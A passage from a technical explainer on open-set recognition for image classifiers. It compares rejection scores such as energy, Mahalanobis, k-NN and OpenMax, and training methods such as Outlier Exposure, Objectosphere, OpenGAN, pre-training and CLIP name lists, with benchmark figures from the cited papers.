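For (5, 0, 0) the score is $\log(e^5 + 2)$, or about 5.01. For (1, −4, −4) it is $\log(e^1 + 2e^{-4})$, or about 1.01. A threshold of 3 would accept the first picture and reject the second, which no threshold on softmax confidence can do.

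The two scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log \max_k p_k = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

so the log of softmax confidence is the top logit minus the energy score. When the network is confident, the two terms on the right are nearly equal, and the energy score is close to the top logit. This is why the energy score and the "max logit" score, which is just $z_{\max}$, usually perform alike.

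According to the familiarity hypothesis, an unknown object's top logit is lower because the object lacks familiar features. This may explain why the level of the logits is useful for rejection. For example, when the logits fall from (4, −2, −2) to (2, −1, −1), softmax confidence stays above 90%, but the energy score drops from 4.0 to 2.1.

Like softmax confidence, the energy score needs only the logits. But it depends on their overall level, which ordinary training does not control directly, because adding the same number to all of a picture's logits leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. Researchers have observed that known pictures usually get higher energy scores, but the loss does not guarantee this for a particular network.

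Evidence that the energy score improves on softmax confidence is mixed. In Stoica and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the energy score had a slightly higher average AUROC (91.0% against 90.7%) but a clearly worse miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5% (42.2% against 31.5%). A developer who compared only AUROC would have picked the worse detector for that false alarm rate. The energy score also failed in a health study of warnings to users.

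Near unknowns remain a problem because they can have high logits and therefore high energy scores. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) describes this as a blind spot shared by all scores that use only the logits.

Several methods try to improve the energy score by changing the features just before the last layer. ReAct caps unusually strong features, while ASH sets weak ones to zero. These changes can help a lot on suitable networks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Yang, Kim and Bahk measured an average AUROC of 82.0% for the plain energy score and 86.2% with ReAct.

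On ViT, a transformer network that processes a picture as a set of patches, ASH lowered the AUROC from 79.3% to 36.8%, which is far worse than guessing. ASH relies on most features being near zero, which is true of networks with ReLU activations but not of transformers.

### Distances between features

The logits summarize the features and can lose evidence that a picture is unusual, so two common scores compare the picture's features directly with those of the training pictures.

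The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average. The developer runs the training pictures through the network and computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary within classes. For a new picture with features $h$, the score is

$$S(X) = -\min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

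The matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within a class. A picture that differs from the class average by 1 in the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary. If it differs by 1 in the second feature instead, the squared distance is 100.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so $\Sigma$ has about 4.2 million entries, and poor estimates of them can ruin the score. According to Roady and colleagues, the original version goes beyond the formula by repeating the calculation at several layers and training a small linear classifier to combine the distances. They count three passes for it, the same as for ODIN.

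Two repairs are popular. One scales every feature vector to the same length before computing distances. The other, the relative Mahalanobis score, takes the picture's distance to each class and subtracts its distance to the average of all the training pictures, so that features unusual for every class count for less.

The nearest-neighbour score, or k-NN, does not use class averages. It stores the features of the training pictures and measures the distance from the new picture to the $k$-th closest one:

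$$S(X) = -\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Developers usually scale the feature vectors to length one before measuring distances. Using the distance to, for example, the fiftieth-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training pictures. The method also works when a class forms several separate clusters, such as dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, and a single average would fall between them.

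Storing and searching the training features takes memory and time. For ImageNet, the features take up about 10 gigabytes, according to Yang, Kim and Bahk. Storing features from fewer pictures can make the k-NN score much less reliable. On ViT, its average AUROC was 77.8% with all the training pictures, 37.0% with a tenth of them and 44.8% with a hundredth. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute such failures to "hubness", a tendency in spaces with many dimensions for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. A picture from an unknown class can then seem close to the training data because it is close to one of these few points.

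Neither score can use a difference that the network's features do not record, such as the one between cats and dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also point out that only a few of the features help to detect any particular unknown class, and which ones depends on the class. The features that separate a fox from a dog may not be the ones that separate a house number from a dog. Without examples of the unknown class, a developer has to choose a general distance that is not the best one for any particular unknown class.

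### Open space risk and OpenMax

Softmax confidence can be high even very far from the training data, so a threshold on it does not rule out distant inputs. In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues defined open space risk as the risk of labelling inputs far from the known training examples. Their definition is general, as Bendale and Boult note, and does not specify how to measure distance or in what space.

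Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to limit this risk. It replaces the softmax function and adds an "unknown" class to the output, without retraining the network. It measures distance between lists of logits instead of pixels. They reasoned that a picture of a hammerhead shark should produce a typical pattern across all the classes, with high logits for other sharks, fairly high ones for whales and low ones for baseballs. A picture designed to make the network classify it as a hammerhead may produce the right hammerhead logit without matching the rest of that pattern.

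The method has two preparatory steps and three steps for each new picture:

1. For each class $j$, average the logit vectors of all the training pictures that the network labels correctly. Call the average $\mu_j$.
2. Measure the distance from each of these pictures to $\mu_j$, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest). The Weibull is a standard model for extreme values. It gives the probability that a distance $d$ is too large for the class:

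$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}}$$

   where $\tau_j$, $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$ are the fitted location, scale and shape.

3. For a new picture with logits $z$, sort the classes by logit and take the top $\alpha$ of them, for example ten. Multiply the logit of the class in place $i$ by the weight

$$\omega_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_j\big(\lVert z - \mu_j \rVert\big)$$

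4. Add up everything that the weights removed and use the total as the logit of the unknown class:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \sum_j z_j (1 - \omega_j)$$

5. Apply the softmax function to the $K+1$ new logits. Reject the picture if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm as printed in the paper has $e^{-(\dots)}$ where step 3 has $F_j$. That would leave the logits of distant pictures almost untouched, the opposite of what the text describes.)

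Suppose a fox gets the logits 6 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for truck. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 95.0%. Let $\alpha = 3$, and suppose the fox's logits are so far from the usual pattern that $F_j$ is 0.9 for both dog and cat. The weight for dog is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.4$, which cuts its logit to 2.4. The weight for cat is 0.7, which cuts its logit to 2.1. The unknown class gets the total removed, 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5, as its logit. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 81.7% and "dog" has 10.0%, so the system rejects the fox. If $F_j$ had been 0.1 for both classes, "dog" would have kept 92.9%.

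OpenMax needs the training pictures and tuned values for three parameters: $\alpha$, the number of extreme distances, and the threshold. Bendale and Boult suggest tuning them on training pictures and a sample of pictures from unknown classes. The weights can also reorder the known classes, so OpenMax sometimes changes the label of a picture that it accepts.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ImageNet pictures from known classes, 15,000 pictures from 360 classes that ImageNet's organisers had dropped, and 15,000 of the fooling images by Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 pictures correctly than softmax confidence with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images. For example, AlexNet had classified one as a baseball with 100% confidence, but OpenMax reduced the baseball probability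 to 0%.

OpenMax was less suited to near unknowns. Bendale and Boult expected that an unfamiliar species of shark might produce nearly the same pattern as a familiar one, so they kept the ordinary confidence threshold in step 5. OpenMax also rejected some known pictures that contained two objects. One was officially labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, but also showed a jeep, and its logits matched neither class's usual pattern.

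Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, because $F_j$ keeps rising with distance. The proof applies to distances between logit vectors. An unknown picture can still produce logits close to a class average, so the proof is little help in predicting how many foxes the system will reject.

An experiment by Roady and colleagues casts doubt on how much the guarantee matters in practice. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, giving it only two features so that they could plot them, and then showed it pictures of clothing. Few of these pictures landed in the distant regions that softmax confidence wrongly accepts. Most fell near the origin, where all the features are weak, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. A method's boundary near the origin may therefore matter more than whether it rejects pictures infinitely far away. Roady and colleagues add that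 a very tight boundary may also reject new pictures of known classes.

### Output scores against feature distances

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared all six methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The near unknowns came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three training runs.

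| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| ODIN | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| Energy | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| k-NN | 80.5% | 80.9% |
| OpenMax | 72.3% | 73.1% |

Softmax confidence, ODIN, energy and k-NN are almost tied. The AUROCs for far unknowns typically varied by about a point between training runs, so the differences between these four there are too small to show which method is best. Mahalanobis and OpenMax are clearly worse on this network.

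The methods differ more on particular kinds of unknowns than they do on average. Yang, Kim and Bahk also tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 pictures as the unknowns, the energy score had an AUROC of 79.2%, k-NN 77.1% and the length-scaled version of Mahalanobis 71.6%. With house numbers, the order reversed, with energy at 83.5%, k-NN at 85.8% and scaled Mahalanobis at 89.7%. Textures gave the same order as house numbers. On this network, the output score was better for near unknowns, and feature distances were better for pictures that look quite different from the training data.

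That rule does not carry over to every network. On Swin, another transformer, Yang, Kim and Bahk used NINCO, a hand-checked set of near unknowns for ImageNet. Scaled Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 90.9% and energy only 84.4%. The average AUROCs over eight sets of unknowns also show how much depends on the network:

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
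|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.2% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
| Energy | 80.3% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Scaled Mahalanobis | 81.1% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| k-NN | 81.5% | 79.5% | 77.8% | 85.9% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 87.5% | 85.1% | 91.0% |

(The three ImageNet figures for plain Mahalanobis come from a run with only 1% of the training pictures. The other distance scores and CORE used all of them.)

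Yang, Kim and Bahk's own method, CORE, splits a picture's features into the part that points along the weights of the winning class and the part left over. The first part alone determines the winning logit, but for pictures of known classes the leftover part tends to point in a direction typical of the class. CORE measures how well the leftover part matches this direction, puts this measure and the energy score on the same scale, and adds them. Combining the two scores makes sense because they often fail on different pictures. The evidence for CORE's lead comes from its inventors, who also report that it trails one competitor by about two points when the unknown classes are very similar to the known ones, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

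Even with the same type of network, the best score can change with the training method. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 scores on their 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that none was always best. The kind of unknown picture accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of score and training method accounted for another 21%, far more than either the score or the training method by itself. SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank, but it worked best on networks trained with the original, simple method, which researchers usually use when developing new scores.

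Detection of unknown classes improved with network accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50. Beyond that level, it declined slightly because some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two pictures, also make the logits and features of known and unknown pictures overlap more.

The k-NN score depended less than softmax confidence on whether the network had labelled a known picture correctly. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown pictures was 89.1% when the known pictures were correctly labelled and 84.0% when they were mislabelled. This makes it better than softmax confidence for detecting new classes, but poor at detecting mislabelled known pictures, where its AUROC was only 63.2%.

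### Very near unknowns

All of these scores do badly when the unknown pictures closely resemble known ones in both class and style. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found such pictures in ImageNet by searching its validation set for wrong labels. They kept 655 pictures that belong to none of the thousand classes, including one of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Because these pictures come from the same collection as the known ones, differences in photographic style give a detector little help.

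They tried 21 scores on eight networks. The best of the 168 combinations still missed 64.4% of the unknown pictures at a false alarm rate of 5%. Some version of the Mahalanobis score was best on six of the eight networks, though often by a small margin. The miss rates for an old and a newer network were:

| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.8% | 70.5% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% |
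| k-NN | 91.5% | 75.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% |
| Scaled relative Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 65.0% |

With softmax confidence as the rejection score, replacing ResNet-50 with EVA-02, a much larger transformer with far more pre-training, reduced the miss rate by about 15 points. Switching from softmax confidence to the best score on ResNet-50 reduced it by less than six.

The set is probably harder than most real uses, because people had already checked every picture in it and accepted it as a member of a known class. The best score for EVA-02 missed 16.9% on NINCO and only 1.2% on a set of plant photographs. The large gap shows that a developer can infer little about very near unknowns from a good result on far ones.

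Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models trained on pictures and captions, which can compare a picture with any written name. For these models, the rejection rule adds names from outside the known classes and rejects a picture that matches them too well. When a language model supplied the names of similar classes, the best miss rate was about 51%. When the list contained the true names of the unknown objects, the same model's miss rate was 6.0%. Its features therefore contained enough information to recognise most of the unknown objects, but the rule depended on having the right names. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that the best way to compare features depends on the unknown class.

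### Choosing a score

Softmax confidence is hard to improve on when the system has to reject both unknown classes and wrong labels on known ones. Li, Sha and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted labels that are correct with the share of known pictures that are accepted and correctly labelled. On CIFAR-100 with near unknowns, softmax confidence scored 67.4, compared with 67.1 for k-NN and 66.6 for energy. They then required each picture to pass two thresholds, one on softmax confidence and one on another score. The best pairing raised the F1 score to only 67.7 for near unknowns, but from 57.0 to 59.2 for far ones. These small gains are optimistic because the researchers chose the best thresholds on the test pictures.

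A developer who only needs to detect new classes can start with softmax confidence and energy, since both are computed directly from the logits. Scaled Mahalanobis is a sensible next step for an ImageNet network if the training images are available, and k-NN is worth trying if there is room to store their features. For networks with elaborate training methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or other feature statistics, because these depend less on the exact size of the logits. ODIN and OpenMax need more tuning, and recent tests give little reason to try them first.

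## Training a network to leave room for unknown classes

If a network's features do not separate foxes from dogs, a better rejection score will not help, but different training might. However, the developer then has to retrain or fine-tune the network, and usually has to guess what the unknown classes will be like, because something in training must stand in for them.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) ranks training examples that stand in for unknown classes by how informative they are. Artificial examples, such as random pixels, are the least informative. Auxiliary examples, such as miscellaneous photographs from the web, are better, and real examples of what the network should reject are best.

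### Outlier images

In Outlier Exposure, the developer shows the network a large collection of miscellaneous pictures during training and penalises it for being confident about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained classifiers and fine-tuned them to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

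The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on pictures from known classes. The second is smallest when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability for an outlier picture $x'$. The weight of the second term is $\lambda$, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to 0.5 for pictures.

Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier picture the logits (6, 3, 0), which puts 95.0% confidence in the first class. The penalty before weighting is 3.05. If training shrinks the logits to (1, 0.5, 0), the penalty falls to 1.18 and the confidence to 50.6%. The lowest possible penalty is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, which the network reaches when all three logits are equal.

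For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, minus the pictures that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Fine-tuning barely changed the CIFAR-10 network's error rate on known classes (5.16% before, 5.27% after). Its average AUROC with softmax confidence rose from 89.3% to 97.8% over eight sets of unknowns. But the gains depended heavily on which unknowns the network met:

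| Known classes | Unknown pictures | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 365 kinds of scene | ImageNet objects | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The scene classifier's outliers came from other parts of ImageNet. It learned to reject objects but hardly improved at rejecting new kinds of scene. The CIFAR-100 network also gained almost nothing on its near unknowns. The CIFAR-10 network did improve on CIFAR-100 pictures, perhaps because the web collection contains many similar pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures themselves from the collection, but other photographs of CIFAR-100 classes, such as foxes, may well have remained.

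### Entropic open-set and Objectosphere losses

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the same penalty on outliers under the name "entropic open-set loss". They then added a term that acts on the length of the feature vector $h$ just before the last layer. With $L_E(x)$ as the entropic open-set loss for a picture, their Objectosphere loss is

$$L_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert h \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is from a known class} \\ \lVert h \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

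The developer chooses a minimum feature length $\xi$ for known pictures. If $\xi$ is 50, a known picture with a feature length of 30 adds a penalty of 400 before weighting, and one with a length of 60 adds none. An outlier adds a penalty unless its features are all zero. If they are all zero and the last layer has no added constants, every logit is zero, so every class gets the same probability.

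Even in ordinary networks, unknown objects tend to activate fewer features and so have shorter feature vectors. The Objectosphere loss increases this difference. In a digit network with ordinary training, Dhamija and colleagues measured an average length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unknown pictures. With the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 76.8 and 2.2.

They also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with half of CIFAR-100's groups of classes as outliers and kept the other half for testing. The table gives the share of known pictures that each network accepted and labelled correctly when its threshold accepted 1% of the unknown pictures.

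| Training | Remaining CIFAR-100 classes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no outliers | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Extra "none" class | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere, confidence multiplied by feature length | 43.3% | 54.5% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from training with outliers, since the simple "none" class did nearly as well as the two new losses when the score didn't include feature length. On house numbers, which look nothing like the outliers, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training. When set to reject 99% of the near unknowns, even the best network in the table rejected or mislabelled more than half of the known CIFAR-10 pictures.

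### Which outliers work

Artificial noise is a poor choice of outlier. When Hendrycks and colleagues used pictures distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Variety helped more than quantity. For a CIFAR-10 network, increasing the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers from 10 to 30 clearly improved detection, but adding more made little difference. Using 50,000 pictures from the web collection worked almost as well as using all of it.

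It is less clear how closely the outliers need to resemble the unknowns the system will meet. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a close resemblance is unnecessary. They trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC on icons and emojis still rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. Dhamija and colleagues found that the outliers' resemblance to the *known* classes mattered more. Training a digit classifier with letters as outliers protected it against CIFAR photographs, but training it with CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. A network can tell digits from photographs using crude cues that don't help it tell digits from letters.

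At a larger scale, Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure often did harm. They used the largest logit as the score and tested networks on an easier and a harder set of unknown classes, with either ImageNet classes or bird species as the known ones:

| Outliers in training | ImageNet, easier | ImageNet, harder | Birds, easier | Birds, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 75.1% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
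| Photographs of places | 82.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% |
| Photographs from Flickr (YFCC15M) | 79.4% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 70.3% |

Wang and colleagues found that detection was worse when the outliers were farther from the test unknowns in the network's feature space. They attribute the method's success on small benchmarks largely to outliers that happened to resemble the test pictures. The emoji result is an exception, but unknowns are unusually easy to detect with a house-number classifier because almost nothing else looks like a house number. For a classifier of bird species, photographs of landscapes are poor substitutes for unfamiliar birds, and a developer would do better to collect pictures of other birds.

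### Synthetic unknowns

If suitable outliers are hard to find, a second network can generate them. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random numbers into examples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve as they are trained against each other. In open-set recognition, researchers hope the generator will produce difficult examples just outside the known classes.

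Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, combined real and invented outliers. They left the classifier as it was and trained a small discriminator $D$ on its features. $D(h)$ is the estimated probability that features $h$ come from a known class, and $G(z)$ is a feature vector that the generator makes from random numbers $z$:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log D(h)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\log(1 - D(h))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

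The discriminator $D$ learns to give known classes a high value and both kinds of outlier a low one, while the generator learns to make features to which $D$ gives a high value.

A discriminator trained only on real outliers can overfit to them, which is the reason for using invented ones as well. Kong and Ramanan trained a discriminator on raw pixels, with 200 Tiny ImageNet classes as known and CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers. It separated new CIFAR-10 pictures from the known classes almost perfectly, but its AUROC on handwritten digits was 10.1%, meaning it ranked a digit as more familiar than a picture from a known class about 90% of the time. A plain discriminator did much better when trained on features instead of pixels. Its AUROC, averaged over four outlier datasets and four test datasets, was 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for OpenGAN.

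OpenGAN also reached 98.4% with no real outliers in the loss, but Kong and Ramanan still needed real outliers to choose when to stop training. A perfect generator would produce features identical to those of known classes, and a discriminator trained against it would become useless. They therefore saved the discriminator at many points during training and kept the one that did best on a validation set of real outliers. The unknowns in this test were also fairly easy, as three of the four datasets were digits, house numbers and street scenes.

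Hendrycks and colleagues directly compared real and generated pictures as training outliers and found that the real ones worked better. For a CIFAR-10 network, outliers from an earlier GAN method raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real outliers raised it to 97.2%. Generators have improved since then. Du later developed one approach that synthesises "virtual" outliers among the network's features and another, Dream-OOD, that generates outlier pictures with a text-guided diffusion model. Even with better pictures, the developer or the method still has to guess where outside the known classes to place them.

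### Prototypes, reconstruction and density

Other methods change how the network represents the known classes and need no outliers. Prototype methods learn one or more reference points for each class and reject pictures whose features lie too far from these points. ARPL, a well-known variant, instead learns a "reciprocal point" for each class that represents everything the class is not. A picture counts as familiar if its features lie far from at least one reciprocal point. This assumes that the features of unknown pictures will stay near the reciprocal points, and an extended version, ARPL+CS, generates confusing examples to encourage that.

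Reconstruction methods train a network to reproduce its input and use a poor copy as a sign of an unknown class. They depend on the network copying only familiar things well. Kong and Ramanan argue that complex, high-resolution pictures are hard to reproduce even when they are familiar. When they trained one type of GAN on CIFAR-10 pixels, its reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 96.8% for its discriminator.

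One could also train a model to estimate how probable a picture is and reject improbable ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with PixelCNN++, which predicts a picture pixel by pixel. After training on CIFAR-10, it rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures, with an AUROC of 15.8%. Outlier Exposure raised this to 75.8%, still well below the 91.8% that softmax confidence had reached on an ordinary classifier. (Researchers have also tried putting human reaction times into the loss.)

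### Is a good closed-set classifier enough?

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) questioned whether special training was worth the trouble. They trained networks in three ways (ordinary training, ARPL and ARPL+CS) on the field's usual small benchmarks, and compared each network's accuracy on known classes with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Across various networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

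Vaze and colleagues then tested whether raising accuracy would also raise the AUROC. They trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied distortions of the training pictures and with label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown Tiny ImageNet classes, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. With the largest logit as the score, it reached 83.0%, above the best published result of 79.3%. ARPL+CS also improved with this training, from 78.2% to 82.5%. Across all six benchmarks, it differed from the improved ordinary classifier by an average of only 0.03 points.

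Earlier papers often compared a carefully trained new method with a poorly trained baseline, and much of the reported progress came from the training. This criticism has held up well, better than the broader suggestion that improving accuracy also improves rejection. Vaze and colleagues left OpenGAN out of their comparison because it uses real outliers to select the model.

Their theoretical argument for it is that a more accurate network should be better calibrated, and a better calibrated network should be less confident about unknown classes. But good calibration on known classes does not guarantee low confidence on unknown ones.

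In later measurements, higher accuracy did not always come with better rejection of unknown classes. Wang and colleagues, including Vaze and Han, trained a CIFAR-10 network with Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. Accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the largest logit on six datasets of mostly far unknowns fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. On tests with held-out classes from the CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet datasets, the average stayed about the same (90.3% without Mixup and 90.7% with it). ARPL+CS had a lower CIFAR-10 accuracy (91.0%) but a higher AUROC on the same six datasets (95.1%).

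Wang and colleagues report that the relationship reversed on large datasets, where more accurate networks did worse at OOD detection. They compared only a few training methods on these datasets, so this is limited evidence of a reversal. The result partly agrees with the slight decline that Krumpl and colleagues found among the most accurate versions of ResNet-50.

Accuracy therefore seems a good guide to how well a network rejects unknown classes when the networks being compared differ mainly in size or in how thoroughly they were trained, but it is a poor guide for comparing training methods. A developer with a mediocre classifier should improve it before trying a special loss function, and then measure rejection separately.

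### Pre-training

Pre-training gives a network useful features from a much larger dataset before it learns the known classes. In 2021, Fort and colleagues used it to raise the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 96%. They took a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and used the Mahalanobis score. Softmax confidence on the same network gave 92%. The Mahalanobis score separated the two datasets about as well as the researchers did by eye.

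The type of network mattered as well as the pre-training:

| Network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC on CIFAR-10 (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet (BiT-M R50x1) | 87.0% | 81.7% |
| Larger ResNet (BiT-M R101x3) | 91.6% | 90.1% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| ViT on top of a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% |

The larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the plain ViT but more than five points worse at rejecting inputs from unknown classes. This is another case where accuracy is a poor guide to rejection when comparing different kinds of network.

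Fort and colleagues next gave the network a few labelled outliers. They trained a small classifier on the ViT's features, with outputs for the 100 known classes and the 10 outlier classes, and used the total probability of the known classes as the acceptance score. The AUROC was 98.7% with one example per outlier class and 99.5% with ten. These examples came from the same ten classes as the outlier test pictures, so the figures apply to a system whose developer already knows which outlier classes to expect, for instance because users have reported the same mistake several times.

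### Names instead of pictures

CLIP makes an even weaker hint possible. It turns pictures and text into vectors in the same space, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of class names, without training on those classes. Fort and colleagues first gave it the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 and tested it with CIFAR-10 pictures as unknowns, which gave an AUROC of 69.5%.

They then added the ten CIFAR-10 names to the list and applied the softmax function to all 110 similarities. The acceptance score was again the total probability of the known names. Without "ship" on the list, CLIP may confidently match a picture of a ship with "sea", but adding "ship" can shift most of the probability to that name and so lower the acceptance score. The AUROC rose to 94.7%, although CLIP had received no outlier pictures. For house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1%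 to 99.7%.

It is hard to know which names to add. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that lengthening the list to cover more of the world made models worse at both classification and rejection. Choosing the extra names more carefully helps, but even when a language model suggested them, the best model in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests missed about half of the very near unknowns.

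### Classes the model has already met

CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, which almost certainly included foxes. Older definitions of open-set recognition treat a class as unknown if it is absent from the training data, and by those definitions hardly any everyday object is unknown to CLIP. Miller and colleagues instead define unknown classes as those missing from the list of names the model can choose from. If "fox" is not on the list, fox is an unknown class even if the training data included many foxes, and the model has to label a fox with some other name.

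In one experiment, six vision-language models labelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures twice, first with all thousand class names available and then with the name of each picture's own class removed. Every label in the second round was wrong, so a good confidence score would have been low for all of them. The best AUROC for separating these wrong labels from the first round's correct ones was 80.2% for CLIP and 85.4% for LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six models. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct labels also kept about 69% of the wrong ones using CLIP's softmax confidence, and about 53% using LanguageBind's best score. These models date from early 2024 or before, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but any model that must choose from a fixed list has the same problem.

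For someone using a classifier, it matters only whether an object's class is on the list, because a wrong label does the same damage whether or not the object appeared in pre-training. Pre-training also matters when judging a test result. Vaze and colleagues noticed that ViT rejected unknown ImageNet classes better than its accuracy would predict, and pointed out that it had already trained on some of those classes. The 96% on CIFAR-10 calls for the same caution, because the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k include dogs, ships and airplanes, so that network had learned to recognise the supposedly unknown objects before the test.

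Part of the benefit seems to carry over to classes that are new in both senses. Fort and colleagues also tested a network on DNA sequences from types of bacteria that scientists discovered after 2016, none of which were in its pre-training data. The AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an older kind of network without pre-training. This gain is much smaller than the picture results would suggest, and some of it may come from the change of network.

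Pre-training on everyday objects is an advantage if a developer expects those objects to be the unknowns. But if the unknowns will be newly described species or products that don't exist yet, the developer needs a test whose unknown classes were also missing from the pre-training data. For their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues pre-trained on unlabelled photographs of places because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. Checking which classes the training data included is much harder for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet.

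## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A detection score ranks pictures from familiar to unfamiliar, but a system also needs a threshold. The developer has to choose one and then find out how it works on unknown classes that played no part in the choice. The steps are, in order:

1. Choose unknown classes like those the system will probably meet.
2. Divide them into validation classes, which help to choose settings, and test classes, which stay untouched until the end.
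3. Fix the threshold.
4. Run the system on the test pictures, and report how many unknown pictures it rejects together with how many known pictures it accepts and labels correctly.

### Choosing the unknown classes

Far unknowns are easy to collect, but they can make a weak detector look good. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) complain in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that some researchers even use random noise, which doesn't show how a method reacts to a real object of an unknown class.

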